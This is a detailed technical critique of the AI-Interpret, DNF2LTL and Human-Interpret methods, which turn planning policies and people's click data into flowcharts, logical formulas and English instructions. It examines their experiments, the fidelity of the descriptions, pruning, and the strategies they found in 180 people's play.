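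In Experiment 4, the feedback groups learned after each round whether their first move had been on the best path. If not, the program told them the right direction and made them wait, for longer the more points they had missed. Everyone played ten test rounds. The flowchart groups did better overall on agreement (p = .001) and score (p = .003) in a robust analysis of variance, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the usual kind. The overall median scores mix tasks with very different payoffs, so the results for each task are more informative:

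| Task in Experiment 4 | Click agreement, flowchart against feedback | Expected score, flowchart against feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing variance | U = 1086, p < .001 | U = 1569, p < .001 |
| Constant variance | U = 1475, p < .001 | U = 1957, p = .004 |
| Decreasing variance | U = 2328, p = .236 | U = 2648.5, p = .937 |

The advantage lasted through all ten rounds, although people in both conditions improved with practice.

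Skirzyński and colleagues' conclusion that flowcharts work better than the usual way of training people seems too strong, because the training they compared against gave feedback on the first move. In the experiments by Callaway and colleagues, people mostly made mistakes in deciding where to look and when to stop, and feedback on the first move teaches almost nothing about either. In more than 95% of rounds, they chose the best path given what they had uncovered. Becker and colleagues describe a tutor that responds to every click, with praise for an optimal one and a delay for a poor one. It improved planning, even in a new environment, so comparing flowcharts with it would have been a more demanding test. That comparison would also have to test people after removing the flowchart, because the tutor is meant to teach a lasting skill, while a flowchart only has to work while it is on the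 screen.

In an earlier study by Callaway and colleagues, people did the constant-variance task with the same rewards and fee but no flowchart, and averaged 6.54 points per round. In Experiment 3, the flowchart group averaged 5.95 and the control group 4.17. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two studies recruited different people, and those in the earlier one played 30 rounds and earned a bonus for their score. Still, it suggests that the flowchart group's advantage is partly due to how poorly the control group played.

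The increasing-variance task raises a similar doubt. Callaway and colleagues first let people play ten practice rounds with all the rewards visible. Afterwards, 95% of first clicks were on leaves, and people who found a 48 on a leaf stopped 81.6% of the time. They had worked out most of the flowchart's rule for themselves. In Experiment 4, the practice rounds came from a different version of the task, so people had less opportunity to work out the rule.

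Becker and colleagues later tested why people struggle with the constant-variance flowchart, using a task that required no planning. Participants had to click on coloured nodes as instructed, with each colour standing for one of the attributes in the rule. The 21 people given the flowchart still reached a mean agreement of only 68.8%. Another 21 people, given two sentences of step-by-step instructions for the same strategy, reached 85.2% (p = .018) and needed 21.0 seconds per round instead of 31.6. Much of the difficulty thus seems to lie in the flowchart format, which makes people propose a click and then check it. The researchers wrote the two sentences by hand, however, so the experiment does not show whether an algorithm could have produced them.

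### Does the selection of demonstrations matter?

Skirzyński and colleagues also checked whether AI-Interpret's way of discarding data was necessary. They compared it with plain LPP, which fails unless it can describe all the demonstrations, and with Binary-Interpret, a version of AI-Interpret that selects demonstrations in a simpler way. Each method ran ten times on each set of demonstrations. The table gives the average share of the optimal reward, counting a failed run as zero, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

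| Task and number of demonstrations | LPP | Binary-Interpret | AI-Interpret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing, 8 | 69% (7) | 69% (7) | 99% (10) |
| Increasing, 64 | 59% (7) | 98% (10) | 98% (10) |
| Increasing, 128 | 39% (4) | 98% (10) | 99% (10) |
| Decreasing, 8 | 9% (1) | 9% (1) | 93% (10) |
| Decreasing, 64 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 94% (10) |
| Decreasing, 128 | 0% (0) | 10% (1) | 95% (10) |
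| Constant, 8 | 47% (6) | 47% (6) | 91% (10) |
| Constant, 64 | 0% (0) | 9% (1) | 75% (10) |
| Constant, 128 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 75% (10) |

Across all four tasks, including one with a different set of rewards, LPP found a formula in 26 of 120 runs and Binary-Interpret found one in 40. The ablation is good evidence that discarding some data is necessary with this DSL, and that how the algorithm chooses what to discard matters.

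LPP did worse with more demonstrations, probably because a larger sample contains more of the policy's rare clicks, and LPP has to find a formula that covers those too. When it succeeded, its formulas could be nearly optimal. Those from its seven successes with eight increasing-variance demonstrations earned 99% of the optimal reward on average.

Oddly, AI-Interpret did worse with more demonstrations in the constant-variance task, earning 91% of the optimal reward with eight but only 75% with 64 or 128. The stopping rule may explain this. The algorithm stops discarding data once a formula passes 70%, even if discarding more might produce one that earns 90%.

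With eight demonstrations, the average is high but the formulas vary a lot. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this variation as the entropy of the results over ten runs on the same data. Here it is 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, which is the value when all ten runs give different results. A reader who saw only one of these formulas could easily mistake it for the only description of the policy. With 64 demonstrations, the entropy was zero in all three tasks, so AI-Interpret returned the same formula every time. A stable result can still be inaccurate, though, since the constant-variance formula was the same in every run and lost a quarter of the reward.

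### What the flowchart leaves out

The obvious objection to AI-Interpret is that it can discard whatever it fails to describe. In the benchmark runs, it kept 59% of the state–action pairs on average. This figure doesn't measure the formula's fidelity, because a formula that LPP learned from those pairs may disagree with some of them and agree with many of the discarded ones. Measuring fidelity would require testing the finished formula on all the pairs, but AI-Interpret tests the reward instead.

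Some omissions barely affect the reward. In the increasing-variance task, suppose all six leaves are open, none shows a 48, and two leaves in different branches show 24. A person following the flowchart stops here, but the optimal policy continues because another click can break the tie. Opening the middle node on the first path raises that path's expected total to 32 if the node shows 8, or to 28 if it shows 4. If the node shows a loss, the agent takes the second path, which is still worth 24. The average of 32, 28, 24 and 24 is 27, so the click gains 3 points for a fee of 1.

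A calculation from the reward distribution shows that this situation, with no 48 and with 24s in at least two of the three branches, comes up in about one round in ten. A click that gains 2 points in those rounds adds only about 0.2 points to an average of 40. Leaving this click out of the flowchart therefore makes sense for someone who wants to score well, but someone reading it to learn how the planner works would wrongly conclude that the planner only ever looks at leaves.

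The 70% threshold allows much larger differences. In the same task, a policy that opened all twelve nodes in every round would earn about 33 points, or 83% of the optimal reward. One that opened all six leaves in every round would earn about 37 points, or 92%. Both would pass the threshold, although neither has a rule about when to stop. AI-Interpret scored well above the threshold in this task, partly because it chooses only among formulas whose rewards are close to the best it has found. In the constant-variance task, it scored just above the threshold.

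In the constant-variance task, Callaway and colleagues' unaided participants earned about 70% of the optimal reward even though 45% of their planning steps were suboptimal. A formula that described those people perfectly would therefore roughly meet AI-Interpret's threshold for describing the optimal policy.

Other researchers have found the same gap when they replace a neural network's policy with a simpler one, usually called a *surrogate*. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man outperformed the network it was supposed to describe, so it cannot have been an exact copy. *ORCAID* (2026), a method that describes policies by sets of rules, reports reward and closeness to the original actions separately. This is useful in its stick-balancing test, where tiny errors in the actions can make the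 stick fall, so a surrogate can be close to the original at every step and still fail.

Measuring only fidelity would be a mistake. *Faithful to What?* (2025) examined simple linear models that closely matched a neural network's output. Some predicted the real data worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. They reproduced most of what the network did but missed the part that made it accurate. Counting matching clicks has a similar weakness, because it gives the same weight to a click that decides the round and one that hardly matters.

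*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) offers a compromise by training a simple policy to stay close to the original mainly in the important states. It also derives a lower bound on how much the simple policy's performance can differ from the original's. One could do something similar here by using the optimal planner's Q values to calculate how many points the formula's choice loses in each state compared with the best choice. The states with the largest losses could then be listed next to the flowchart.

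The experiments with people don't show whether the flowchart matches the policy, because click agreement only compares people with the flowchart. If AI-Interpret had returned "open all the leaves", people might have followed it even more closely. *ReShap* (2026) has the same limitation, because its 50 participants tried to infer what a decision tree would do in situations from Ms. Pac-Man. The tree also outperformed the network it stood in for, so a person could predict the tree perfectly without being able to predict the network.

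Skirzyński and colleagues made this choice because they were designing decision aids, and for that purpose a simple rule that earns almost as much as the optimal one is better than a faithful rule nobody can follow. In their follow-up, Becker and colleagues call the results "lossy simplifications" and defend them by arguing that they improve people's decisions. They also accept that some optimal strategies may be too complex for any verbal description to approximate well.

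But Becker and colleagues also present the method as a general way to interpret policies learned by reinforcement learning, and improvements in people's decisions don't support that claim. Someone who wants to know what a policy will do needs to know where the description is wrong. With AI-Interpret this would be easy to find out, since the researchers can compute the policy's choice in any state.

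Even a formula that matched every click would leave out the calculation that produced the clicks. If the fee rose from 1 to 7, it would exceed the 6 points gained on average by opening the last leaf in the earlier example, so a recalculated policy would stop at 24. People following the flowchart would still open the leaf, because the flowchart doesn't include the fee.

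## Shortening a formula and putting it into words

Becker and colleagues turn a formula into instructions that people can carry out directly, whereas a flowchart requires them to propose a node and then check it. Their algorithm DNF2LTL, named after disjunctive normal form and linear temporal logic, converts the formula into a procedure and prunes it. A predicate dictionary then translates the procedure into English. For example, the leaves-first formula becomes `not(is_observed) AND is_leaf UNTIL is_max_observed`, and then an instruction to click on unobserved leaves until one of them uncovers a 48.

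The original formula and the instruction can lead to different behaviour after a slip. Suppose someone finds a 48 and then opens another leaf by mistake, which shows 24. The formula allows no further clicks, because a 48 is open somewhere in the tree. The stopping test in the instruction applies only to the last node, so a person who rereads the instruction at this point would keep clicking.

### From conditions to steps

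DNF2LTL takes four inputs: the formula, the demonstrations that led to it, a list of predicates that may serve as stopping conditions, and a list of predicates to remove from the formula. In Human-Interpret, every predicate on the first list is also on the second. The algorithm splits the formula into its ANDs and removes the listed predicates from each. The leaves-first rule has only one AND, which loses its test for the maximum and becomes `not(is_observed) AND is_leaf`. On its own, this would make the agent open all six leaves, so the algorithm has to recover the stopping rule from the demonstrations.

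In a two-round example, the agent finds a 48 on its second click in round A, and in round B it opens all six leaves without finding one.

| Round | Open so far | Next action | Unopened leaf? | Last node showed 48? | All leaves open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | nothing | open a leaf | yes | no | no |
| A | −24 | open a leaf | yes | no | no |
| A | −24, 48 | stop | no | yes | no |
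| B | five leaves, no 48 | open the last leaf | yes | no | no |
| B | six leaves, no 48 | stop | no | no | yes |

A suitable UNTIL condition is false while the agent is opening leaves and becomes true when it stops. DNF2LTL tries single predicates and pairs of predicates joined by OR. "The last node showed 48" works in round A but never becomes true in round B. "All leaves are open" works only in round B, but the two predicates joined by OR work in both rounds.

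About 18% of rounds have no 48 on any leaf, so a set of 64 demonstrations should contain around 11 like round B. The short procedural formula with one stopping condition is strictly false of those rounds, because in temporal logic "X UNTIL Y" requires Y to happen eventually. The formula that Becker and colleagues obtained has both conditions. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

`not(is_observed) AND has_largest_depth UNTIL (are_leaves_observed OR is_previous_observed_max)`

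This version also replaces `is_leaf` with a test for the deepest unopened nodes. Both tests select the same nodes while any leaf is unopened. Once all the leaves are open, the deepest unopened nodes are the middle ones, so without the condition `are_leaves_observed` a person would go on to open those, whereas with `is_leaf` they would have nothing left to click.

If a formula has several ANDs, DNF2LTL also has to put them in order. For each demonstration, it records which AND is true at each click. Whenever one AND becomes false at the moment another becomes true, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. It then follows the arrows to find the longest sequences. If an arrow leads back to an AND already in the sequence, the sequence ends in a loop, which later becomes "GOTO step 1" or similar. The algorithm groups demonstrations that fit the same sequence and looks for UNTIL conditions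 in each group separately. If several conditions fit, it chooses the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Sometimes the demonstrations can't settle this choice. The agent that first opens the three nodes next to the start and then opens anything always changes its behaviour after the third click. The condition for this change could be "all the nodes next to the start are open" or "at least three nodes are open", which the DSL can also express. Both become true at the same click in every round, so they make the demonstrations equally probable. Yet the first suggests that the agent wants to see all the immediate outcomes, and the second that it has a habit of making three clicks.

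The conversion can also loosen a rule. When a demonstration ends before the sequence does, the algorithm looks for an UNLESS condition that would explain the early stop. If it finds none, it inserts `UNLESS false`, an exception that never applies, and the resulting procedure can involve more clicking than the demonstrations did. If it finds no UNTIL condition, it tries again without stripping any predicates. If that fails, it uses a default called HOLD, which means repeating the step for as long as it applies.

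Skirzyński and colleagues use another tolerance setting in Human-Interpret to let the algorithm choose an UNTIL condition that is incompatible with up to half of the demonstrations.

The last step can lose the most information. When the demonstrations produce several sequences, DNF2LTL builds a procedure for each but returns only the one with the highest likelihood after pruning. If the agent goes from A to B in some rounds and from A to C in others, the instruction covers only one of the two patterns in the original formula.

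### Pruning by probability

DNF2LTL prunes each procedure by going through the predicates in its ANDs one at a time. It removes a predicate if the observed choices are more probable without it.

In this made-up example, one leaf is open and five are closed. The 12 legal actions are stopping and opening any one of the 11 closed nodes. Suppose that, under the description, the person opens an unopened leaf that is the sibling of the last node, meaning the other leaf on the same fork. Suppose also that people depart from any description 10% of the time, choosing with equal probability among the actions it forbids.

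| Description | Sibling leaf | Each of the other 4 leaves | Each of the 7 remaining actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unopened leaf, sibling of the last node | 0.9 | 0.1/11 ≈ 0.009 | 0.1/11 ≈ 0.009 |
| Unopened leaf | 0.9/5 = 0.18 | 0.9/5 = 0.18 | 0.1/7 ≈ 0.014 |

If every recorded click is on a leaf and a share p of them go to the sibling, the average log-likelihoods are:

with the sibling condition: p · ln 0.9 + (1 − p) · ln(0.1/11)

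without it: ln(0.9/5)

Each click on the sibling is 5 times as probable with the condition, and each click on another leaf is 19.8 times as probable without it. If p is the fraction of clicks that go to the sibling, the clicks are equally probable under both descriptions when p · ln 5 = (1 − p) · ln 19.8, which gives p ≈ 0.65. Pruning removes the condition if fewer than about 65% of the clicks go to the sibling.

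Someone choosing leaves at random would click the sibling 20% of the time. A group that clicks it 60% of the time clearly prefers siblings, but the pruned description won't mention this. The cut-off also depends on the assumed error rate. It is about 77% with an error rate of 1% and about 50% with an error rate of 30%. A preference can therefore appear in or vanish from the English description because of a number that has nothing to do with the preference itself. (Human-Interpret treats the error rate as unknown when it compares sets of strategies.)

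This pruning makes sense for noisy data, because a description that predicts 90% sibling clicks is also wrong about people who make 60%. When every recorded choice fits the procedure, pruning does nothing, because loosening an AND cannot make any recorded choice more probable.

Checking one predicate at a time can also miss improvements. In this tree, "is a leaf" and "lies on the third level" are true of the same nodes. If a formula contains both, removing only one changes nothing, so the algorithm keeps both, even if removing both would make the clicks more probable.

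### Minimising without changing the meaning

Logicians and circuit designers use a stricter way to shorten a formula, which keeps its truth value the same in every case. The standard method, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, lists every combination of truth values that makes the formula true, merges combinations that differ in a single predicate, and then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers the whole list.

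For the agent that opens the three nodes next to the start and then anything, Skirzyński and colleagues give a formula that looks like this with the predicates renamed:

`(unopened AND next_to_start AND not(all_three_open)) OR (unopened AND all_three_open)`

Three predicates have eight combinations of truth values, and the formula is true for three of them:

| Node unopened? | Next to the start? | All three nodes next to the start open? |
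| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, so they merge into "unopened and next to the start". The last two differ only in the middle column and merge into "unopened, with all three open". The middle row can't occur in the task, but the formula is true of it, so the merging is valid. The result has four tests instead of five:

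`(unopened AND next_to_start) OR (unopened AND all_three_open)`

The test that disappeared, `not(all_three_open)`, was superfluous, because an unopened node next to the start already implies that the three are not all open. Pruning by probability would keep this test. The rule removes a test only if that increases the likelihood, and removing this one leaves the likelihood unchanged because the formula still accepts the same actions. DNF2LTL strips this particular test earlier because it is a possible stopping condition. In general, however, the pruning rule as Becker and colleagues state it keeps superfluous tests and removes only tests that make a difference, which is the opposite of exact minimisation.

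Exact minimisation does not always shorten a formula. The leaves-first formula is true for only one of its eight combinations, so there is nothing to merge and it is already as short as possible. Minimising formulas with many predicates also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each predicate. Five predicates have 32 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion.

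The method suits questions about machines better than it suits human data. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people who work with them. It handles controllers built from conditional rules as well as ones learned by reinforcement learning. If a worker asks when the robot picks up a part, a program could list the recorded situations in which the robot does so and those in which it doesn't, then find the shortest formula that separates them. The answer would be exact for the recorded situations but a guess for combinations that never came up, because the program could assign those whichever truth value makes the formula shorter.

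Hayes and Shah want non-experts to be able to diagnose faults, and pruning by probability would be risky for that purpose. For example, a robot might be meant to wait until people have moved away but fail to do so 40% of the time. Pruning could remove the waiting condition from the description, so users would lose the clue to the fault.

Exact minimisation would instead search for a formula that separates the failures from the successes. If the predicates don't capture that difference, no formula fits, because the same truth values lead to different actions. People's clicks contain many such cases, so an exact method would have little usable data.

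### The predicate dictionary

The last stage is mechanical. The program cuts the procedural formula at each NEXT and translates the pieces one by one using fixed templates.

| Part of the formula | English |
| --- | --- |
| A predicate | An action word, followed by the phrase for the predicate |
| A negated predicate | An item in a list headed "Do not …" |
| UNTIL a condition | "Repeat this step until …" |
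| UNLESS a condition | "Unless …, in which case stop at the previous step" |
| HOLD | "Repeat this step as long as possible" |
| A loop | "GOTO step …" |
| A step that accepts everything | Stop, or pick at random and then stop |
| A step that accepts nothing | Do not click anything |

A researcher fills in the action word, the objects and the rewards for each task. Becker and colleagues used the same procedural formula for two games, one about planning a road trip and one about choosing a mortgage. In the first, the "deepest unopened nodes" became the most distant hotels whose prices the person had not yet looked up. In the second, they became the longest-term interest rates not yet clicked. The maximum became the "lowest possible" price or rate, which, unlike "a 48", would still make sense if the numbers changed.

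Becker and colleagues report that the earlier flowcharts also relied on a predefined dictionary, but its phrases had to work as questions about a node. For the newer instructions, they tried several wordings in pilot studies and kept those that people followed most closely. This is a sensible way to design a decision aid, but it selects for phrases that produce the right clicks in one task, and a phrase can do that without matching the predicate in every state.

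For Human-Interpret, Skirzyński and colleagues adapted the dictionary for researchers, using terms from graph theory and breaking compound predicates into lists of conditions. The output can be very clear, as in one description that has the person keep clicking on unobserved leaves until all the leaves are open or the last node uncovers a 48. But the dictionary calls nodes next to the start "roots", although in graph theory a tree has only one root, which here would be the start itself. A reader who knows the usual meaning would misunderstand an instruction to click on unobserved roots.

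Other outputs are hard to follow. One begins with "Click on random nodes" and then forbids nodes that are "non-leaves that have children with the non-highest value on their level". The formula behind this is a double negative:

`not(not(has_child_highest_level_value) AND not(is_leaf))`

This is logically equivalent to `has_child_highest_level_value OR is_leaf`. The step accepts a leaf, or a node with a child that shows the highest value on its level. At the start of a round no values are visible, so it accepts only leaves. Simplifying the formula this way before translating it would have produced a much better sentence.

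The English is also inaccurate. When a child is closed, the test for the highest value is false, so the formula rejects the child's parent. But a reader would naturally take "children with the non-highest value" to mean children whose values are known. No values are known at the start of a round, so the reader would conclude that every node is allowed.

Skirzyński and colleagues summarized each strategy by hand. Their summary of this one, "Click two sibling final outcomes and maybe one random outcome", is far easier to understand than the automatic text, but it is their own interpretation of the strategy.

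The formula and the English can also contradict each other. In the published English description of the strategy of opening leaves in sibling pairs, the person makes the second click on a sibling of the last node. The formula printed below it instead requires the last node to have shown the highest value. The formula is probably a misprint, since the English fits the rest of the strategy. Readers can notice the mistake only because the paper prints both versions.

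### Tests of the instructions

In the first of two experiments by Becker and colleagues, the colour-matching task, people followed the constant-variance strategy more closely with two hand-written sentences than with a flowchart. Median agreement was 92.0% with the sentences and 59.8% with the flowchart, a larger gap than the one between the means. Participants lost 20 cents of a $2 bonus for every round in which they made a wrong click or finished early, so both groups had a reason to be careful.

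The advantage seems to have grown with practice. Agreement rose by about 1.3 percentage points per round for people using the sentences (p = .002) and stayed flat for people using the flowchart (p = .66). The fitted starting levels did not differ significantly (p = .198). The clicks made with the sentences would also have earned more in the original planning task, at 6.6 points against 5.5. With 21 people per group, however, this difference was not significant (p = .09).

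The computer worked out which attributes applied to each node and coloured the node accordingly, so participants never had to judge whether a node was on the best path so far. This let the experiment test the format on its own, but it also means the results don't show whether people understand the phrases in a predicate dictionary.

The second experiment tested instructions that the full method had produced. It compared 54 people who received no advice with 55 who saw the instructions on the screen and were free to ignore them. Everyone played eight rounds of each game.

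In the road trip game, players chose a route to a city with an airport and could look up hotel prices for $10 each. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45. Airport hotels cost $260 to $380, except for one at $20. In the mortgage game, players chose among three plans with hidden interest rates, and they could reveal up to three rates for free. Each plan had one rate for the first year, one for the next few years, and one for the long remainder of the loan. The plan with falling rates was always the cheapest.

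The main measure was *far-sightedness*, the share of a player's first few look-ups that concerned the most distant outcomes.

| Measure (mean) | Mortgage, no advice | Mortgage, advice | Road trip, no advice | Road trip, advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far-sightedness | 50.8% | 83.3% | 35.1% | 63.8% |
| Click agreement | 50.4% | 82.9% | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Result | cheapest plan in 46.8% of rounds | cheapest plan in 80.7% of rounds | 237.4 points | 276.3 points |

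All these differences are significant (p ≤ .001), and the gain in far-sightedness was present from the start. The instructions clearly helped, but people in the road trip game followed them only about half of the time. Across both games, in the rounds where players departed from the strategy, they began with a nearby outcome 35% of the time and looked nothing up 21.1% of the time. In another 31.4% of these rounds, they began with a distant outcome as advised but then deviated, usually on the second click.

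It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the automatic translation. No group received a flowchart, because Becker and colleagues thought the first experiment had settled that question "conclusively". That seems too strong for a study of 42 people with a p-value of .018. No group received a simple hint written by hand, either. In the mortgage game, players had three free clicks and there were three long-term rates, so the whole instruction amounts to "click the last column", which a researcher could have written without an algorithm.

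Each game also tested only half of the stopping rule, which was to stop after seeing all the distant outcomes or finding the best possible one. In the mortgage game, the best possible rate was 0%, which never ended a search. In the road trip game, one airport hotel always cost $20, the lowest price, so anyone who had looked up all the airport hotels had already found it. Exact minimisation with knowledge of the game could have removed the redundant condition in each game.

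In the road trip game, following the full rule can waste money. The introduction told players that one airport hotel always cost $20. If there are two airport cities and the first hotel costs $320, the other must cost $20, but a player following the rule still pays $10 to look it up.

Becker and colleagues leave open whether the advice gave people insight into why the strategy works or whether they simply complied with it, and this case bears on that question. They suggest asking participants why they followed the advice and testing whether they understood its logic. The recorded look-ups might already contain some evidence. A player who understood the purpose of the advice could travel to the last airport hotel without looking up its price, while one who was only complying would pay to see it. Click agreement, however, counts the skipped look-up as an error.

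## Describing the planning strategies of 180 people

Human-Interpret is meant to find out how people already plan, including when they plan badly, whereas flowcharts and instructions help them plan better. Psychologists often begin with an algorithm that people might use and test how well it predicts their choices. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes decision tree search as the main computational framework of this kind. In decision tree search, a person imagines actions and their outcomes branch by branch. Human-Interpret instead starts from the clicks and searches for a description of them.

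The clicks come from an experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which 180 people played the increasing-variance task. Each person played 20 training rounds and 10 test rounds, for 5,400 rounds across all participants. One group received no feedback, another received feedback on its first move, and a third received feedback on every click to teach them the optimal strategy. Human-Interpret pools all three groups and both kinds of rounds, so its results don't show how often untrained people use each strategy.

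Jain and colleagues had already analysed these data by hand, grouping similar click sequences and writing a general strategy to reproduce each group. This took about 120 days and produced 79 strategies. Their program, the Computational Microscope, then used Bayesian inference to assign a strategy to every round, taking into account the same person's earlier and later rounds. Skirzyński and colleagues treated the 79 strategies as the correct answers when they tested Human-Interpret.

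### Sorting the rounds into clusters

Human-Interpret first sorts the rounds into k clusters, each represented by a softmax policy:

π_i(a | s) = exp(w_i · f(s, a)) / Σ exp(w_i · f(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′

Here f(s, a) is a list of 19 features of the state and the action, and w_i is the list of weights for cluster i. These features include whether the node is a leaf, how many of its siblings are open, whether it lies on the best path so far, whether the last click showed the highest possible value, and how much the person can expect to earn by stopping now.

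For example, suppose a policy assigns a score of 2 to each leaf, 1 to stopping and 0 to each inner node. Before the first click, it has a 13.9% chance of opening each of the six leaves, a 1.9% chance of opening each of the six inner nodes, and a 5.1% chance of stopping.

Nobody knows in advance which rounds belong together or what the weights should be. Expectation-maximisation (EM) solves both problems by alternating between them:

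1. Choose starting weights for the k policies.
2. Calculate how probable each round is under each policy, and divide the round among the policies in proportion.
3. Refit each policy's weights, counting every round according to the policy's share of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

A round's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Suppose policy A gives each of the three actions in a round a probability of 0.5, while policy B gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The products are 0.125 and 0.0081, so about 94% of the round goes to A. EM divides rounds rather than people, so someone who changes strategy during the experiment can contribute to several clusters.

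The likelihood that Skirzyński and colleagues print for this step is different. They say that EM maximises

Σ over clusters Σ over rounds Σ over actions π_i(a | s)

which adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the example, A would get 1.5 and B would get 1.81, so B would win despite making the third action almost impossible. The sum also has a worse problem. Each cluster's weights appear only in that cluster's own term, and the terms all have the same form, so the weights that are best for one cluster are best for every cluster. A program that fully maximised this sum would produce k copies of one policy. The usual likelihood for such a mixture, with equal weights for the clusters, is

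Π over rounds [ Σ over clusters (1/k) Π over actions π_i(a | s) ]

and Skirzyński and colleagues use a formula of this form later, when they choose the number of clusters. The journal version, which Skirzyński and colleagues published in 2023, repeats the sum. Since the clusters they report clearly differ, the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the program.

### From a cluster to a formula

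Human-Interpret next simplifies each softmax policy by keeping only the actions with the highest score in each state. It plays 128 rounds with the simplified policy, and these *rollouts* become the demonstrations that AI-Interpret tries to describe.

In the example above, the simplified policy opens each leaf with a probability of one sixth and does nothing else until all the leaves are open. The original policy sometimes stops early, about 17% of the time when one leaf is left. The simplified policy never does, because opening a leaf always scores higher than stopping. An occasional tendency to stop early can therefore disappear before the search for a formula begins.

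A limit on the *divergence* replaces AI-Interpret's usual reward threshold. The divergence is the difference between what the formula and the fitted policy earn, divided by what the optimal policy earns. The limit is 0.2. The optimal policy earns 39.97 points per round, so the formula's reward may differ by about 8 points. (As printed, the difference keeps its sign, so a formula that earned far too little would always pass. Skirzyński and colleagues elsewhere call the limit a "maximum difference", which suggests that they use the absolute value.)

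This limit excludes some bad descriptions but not others. A person who never clicks earns 0 points on average. A person who opens the three nodes next to the start and then takes the best path gains 2.6 points from the information but loses 3 for the clicks, a net of −0.4. The divergence between these strategies is only 0.01, although one involves three clicks and the other none, so only the fit to the demonstrations can distinguish them.

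The limit also requires knowing the optimal policy, or a good approximation of it. This is easy in a small tree, but Skirzyński and colleagues also suggest applying the method to chess, by giving players a second board on which to try out moves. Nobody can calculate the best way to think about a chess position, so the researchers would need a different standard for chess.

Human-Interpret then turns the formula into a procedure in English.

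### Choosing among sets of strategies

Human-Interpret repeats these steps for every number of clusters from 1 to 20. Comparing the resulting sets of descriptions requires the probability of people's actions under each description, including actions the description forbids, so the method adds an *error model*. In this model, a person picks uniformly at random from the allowed actions with probability 1 − ε, and from the forbidden ones with probability ε. Each description has its own ε, which the method treats as unknown.

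The example below uses an error rate of 10% and three of the descriptions the method found. The figures are the probabilities of three made-up rounds.

| What the person does | Open leaves until a 48 appears | Do not click | Anything is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens a leaf (−24), opens a leaf (48), stops | 0.0243 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Opens a leaf (24), stops | 0.0021 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
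| Opens a leaf (24), opens a leaf (24), stops | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The first person clearly follows the leaves-first strategy. The second may have a sensible rule, such as stopping at any large gain, but "Do not click" is the best match among the available descriptions. The third person's actions look random. A description can therefore be assigned to a round it fits poorly, because no other description fits better.

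Human-Interpret chooses the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours sets of descriptions that make the recorded actions probable, with a penalty for each free parameter. But Human-Interpret discards any set in which AI-Interpret failed to describe even one cluster. Skirzyński and colleagues reason that such a set is not useful for understanding people. This rule favours small sets, because each extra cluster adds a chance of failure. If each cluster independently had a 5% chance of failing, for example, 77% of sets with 5 clusters would be kept, but only 36% of sets with 20. The rule also hides the clusters that the vocabulary can't describe, which are the ones a psychologist looking for new strategies would want to see.

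The results vary from run to run, so the full method runs Human-Interpret ten times and reports a strategy only if it appears in at least seven runs. Skirzyński and colleagues chose seven by checking which threshold agreed best with the manual analysis. They ran the algorithm 21 times, formed all 352,716 possible groups of ten runs, used 70% of the groups to choose the threshold and tested it on the rest.

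This is weaker than an ordinary test on new data. All the groups come from the same 21 runs, and two groups share almost five runs on average. The standard errors are tiny (0.0002 for one of the scores) because there are so many groups, but they don't show how the scores would change with new participants. The same people also supplied the data for both fitting the descriptions and measuring their fit. Within these limits, the method is fairly stable. Two applications have about an 80% chance of returning the same strategies, and when they don't, they differ by 1.45 strategies on average.

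### The five strategies it found

The typical result contains five strategies. The table combines several measures that Skirzyński and colleagues report for them:

- *Match to the fitted model* compares the description with the softmax policy. It averages two proportions, the share of the description's simulated actions that agree with the model and the share of the model's that agree with the description.
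- *Actions allowed* is the share of people's actual actions in the cluster that the description permits.
- *Relative likelihood* is how probable people's actions are, on average, compared with how probable they would be if everyone followed the description.

| Strategy | Frequency, Human-Interpret | Frequency, manual analysis | Match to the fitted model | Actions allowed | Relative likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
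| Open leaves in sibling pairs until a 48 appears | 31% | 0.36% | 98% | 89% | 77% |
| Do not click | 22.6% | 13.2% | 100% | 46% | 26% |
| Open leaves until a 48 appears | 16.7% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| Open all the leaves in sibling pairs | 6.3% | none | 73% | 61% | 36% |
| Random planning | 4.3% | 1.2% | 53% | 100% | 100% |

The English for the strategy of opening sibling pairs until a 48 appears has three steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

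1. Click on an unobserved leaf.
2. Unless the last node uncovered a 48, click on an unobserved leaf that is its sibling.
3. Go back to step 1, unless you have observed all the leaves or the last node uncovered a 48.

This is a specific, testable claim about how people search. It uses 13 predicates, compared with 5 for the leaves-first strategy, but describes its cluster slightly better.

The English description of random planning is far less informative. It begins "Terminate or click on some random nodes and then terminate", and the person repeats this as long as possible. Its formula is `True`, which allows every action in every state. The formula for "Do not click" is `False`. Of the four strategies that also appear in the manual analysis, these two have formulas that are logical constants and use no predicate about the tree. The other two are versions of opening leaves until a 48 appears.

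The two analyses disagree most about sibling pairs, which account for 31% of behaviour according to Human-Interpret and 0.36% according to Jain and colleagues. Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that the manual analysis assigned most of these rounds to the more general leaves-first strategy. They note that people's actions in this cluster are more probable under the sibling description than under the strategies that the Computational Microscope assigned. Their explanation is plausible, because the combined share of the two strategies is much closer, at 48% for Human-Interpret and 37% for the manual analysis. Chance is unlikely to produce so many pairs, because someone who opens all six leaves in random order will open them in sibling pairs in only one round out of 15 on average.

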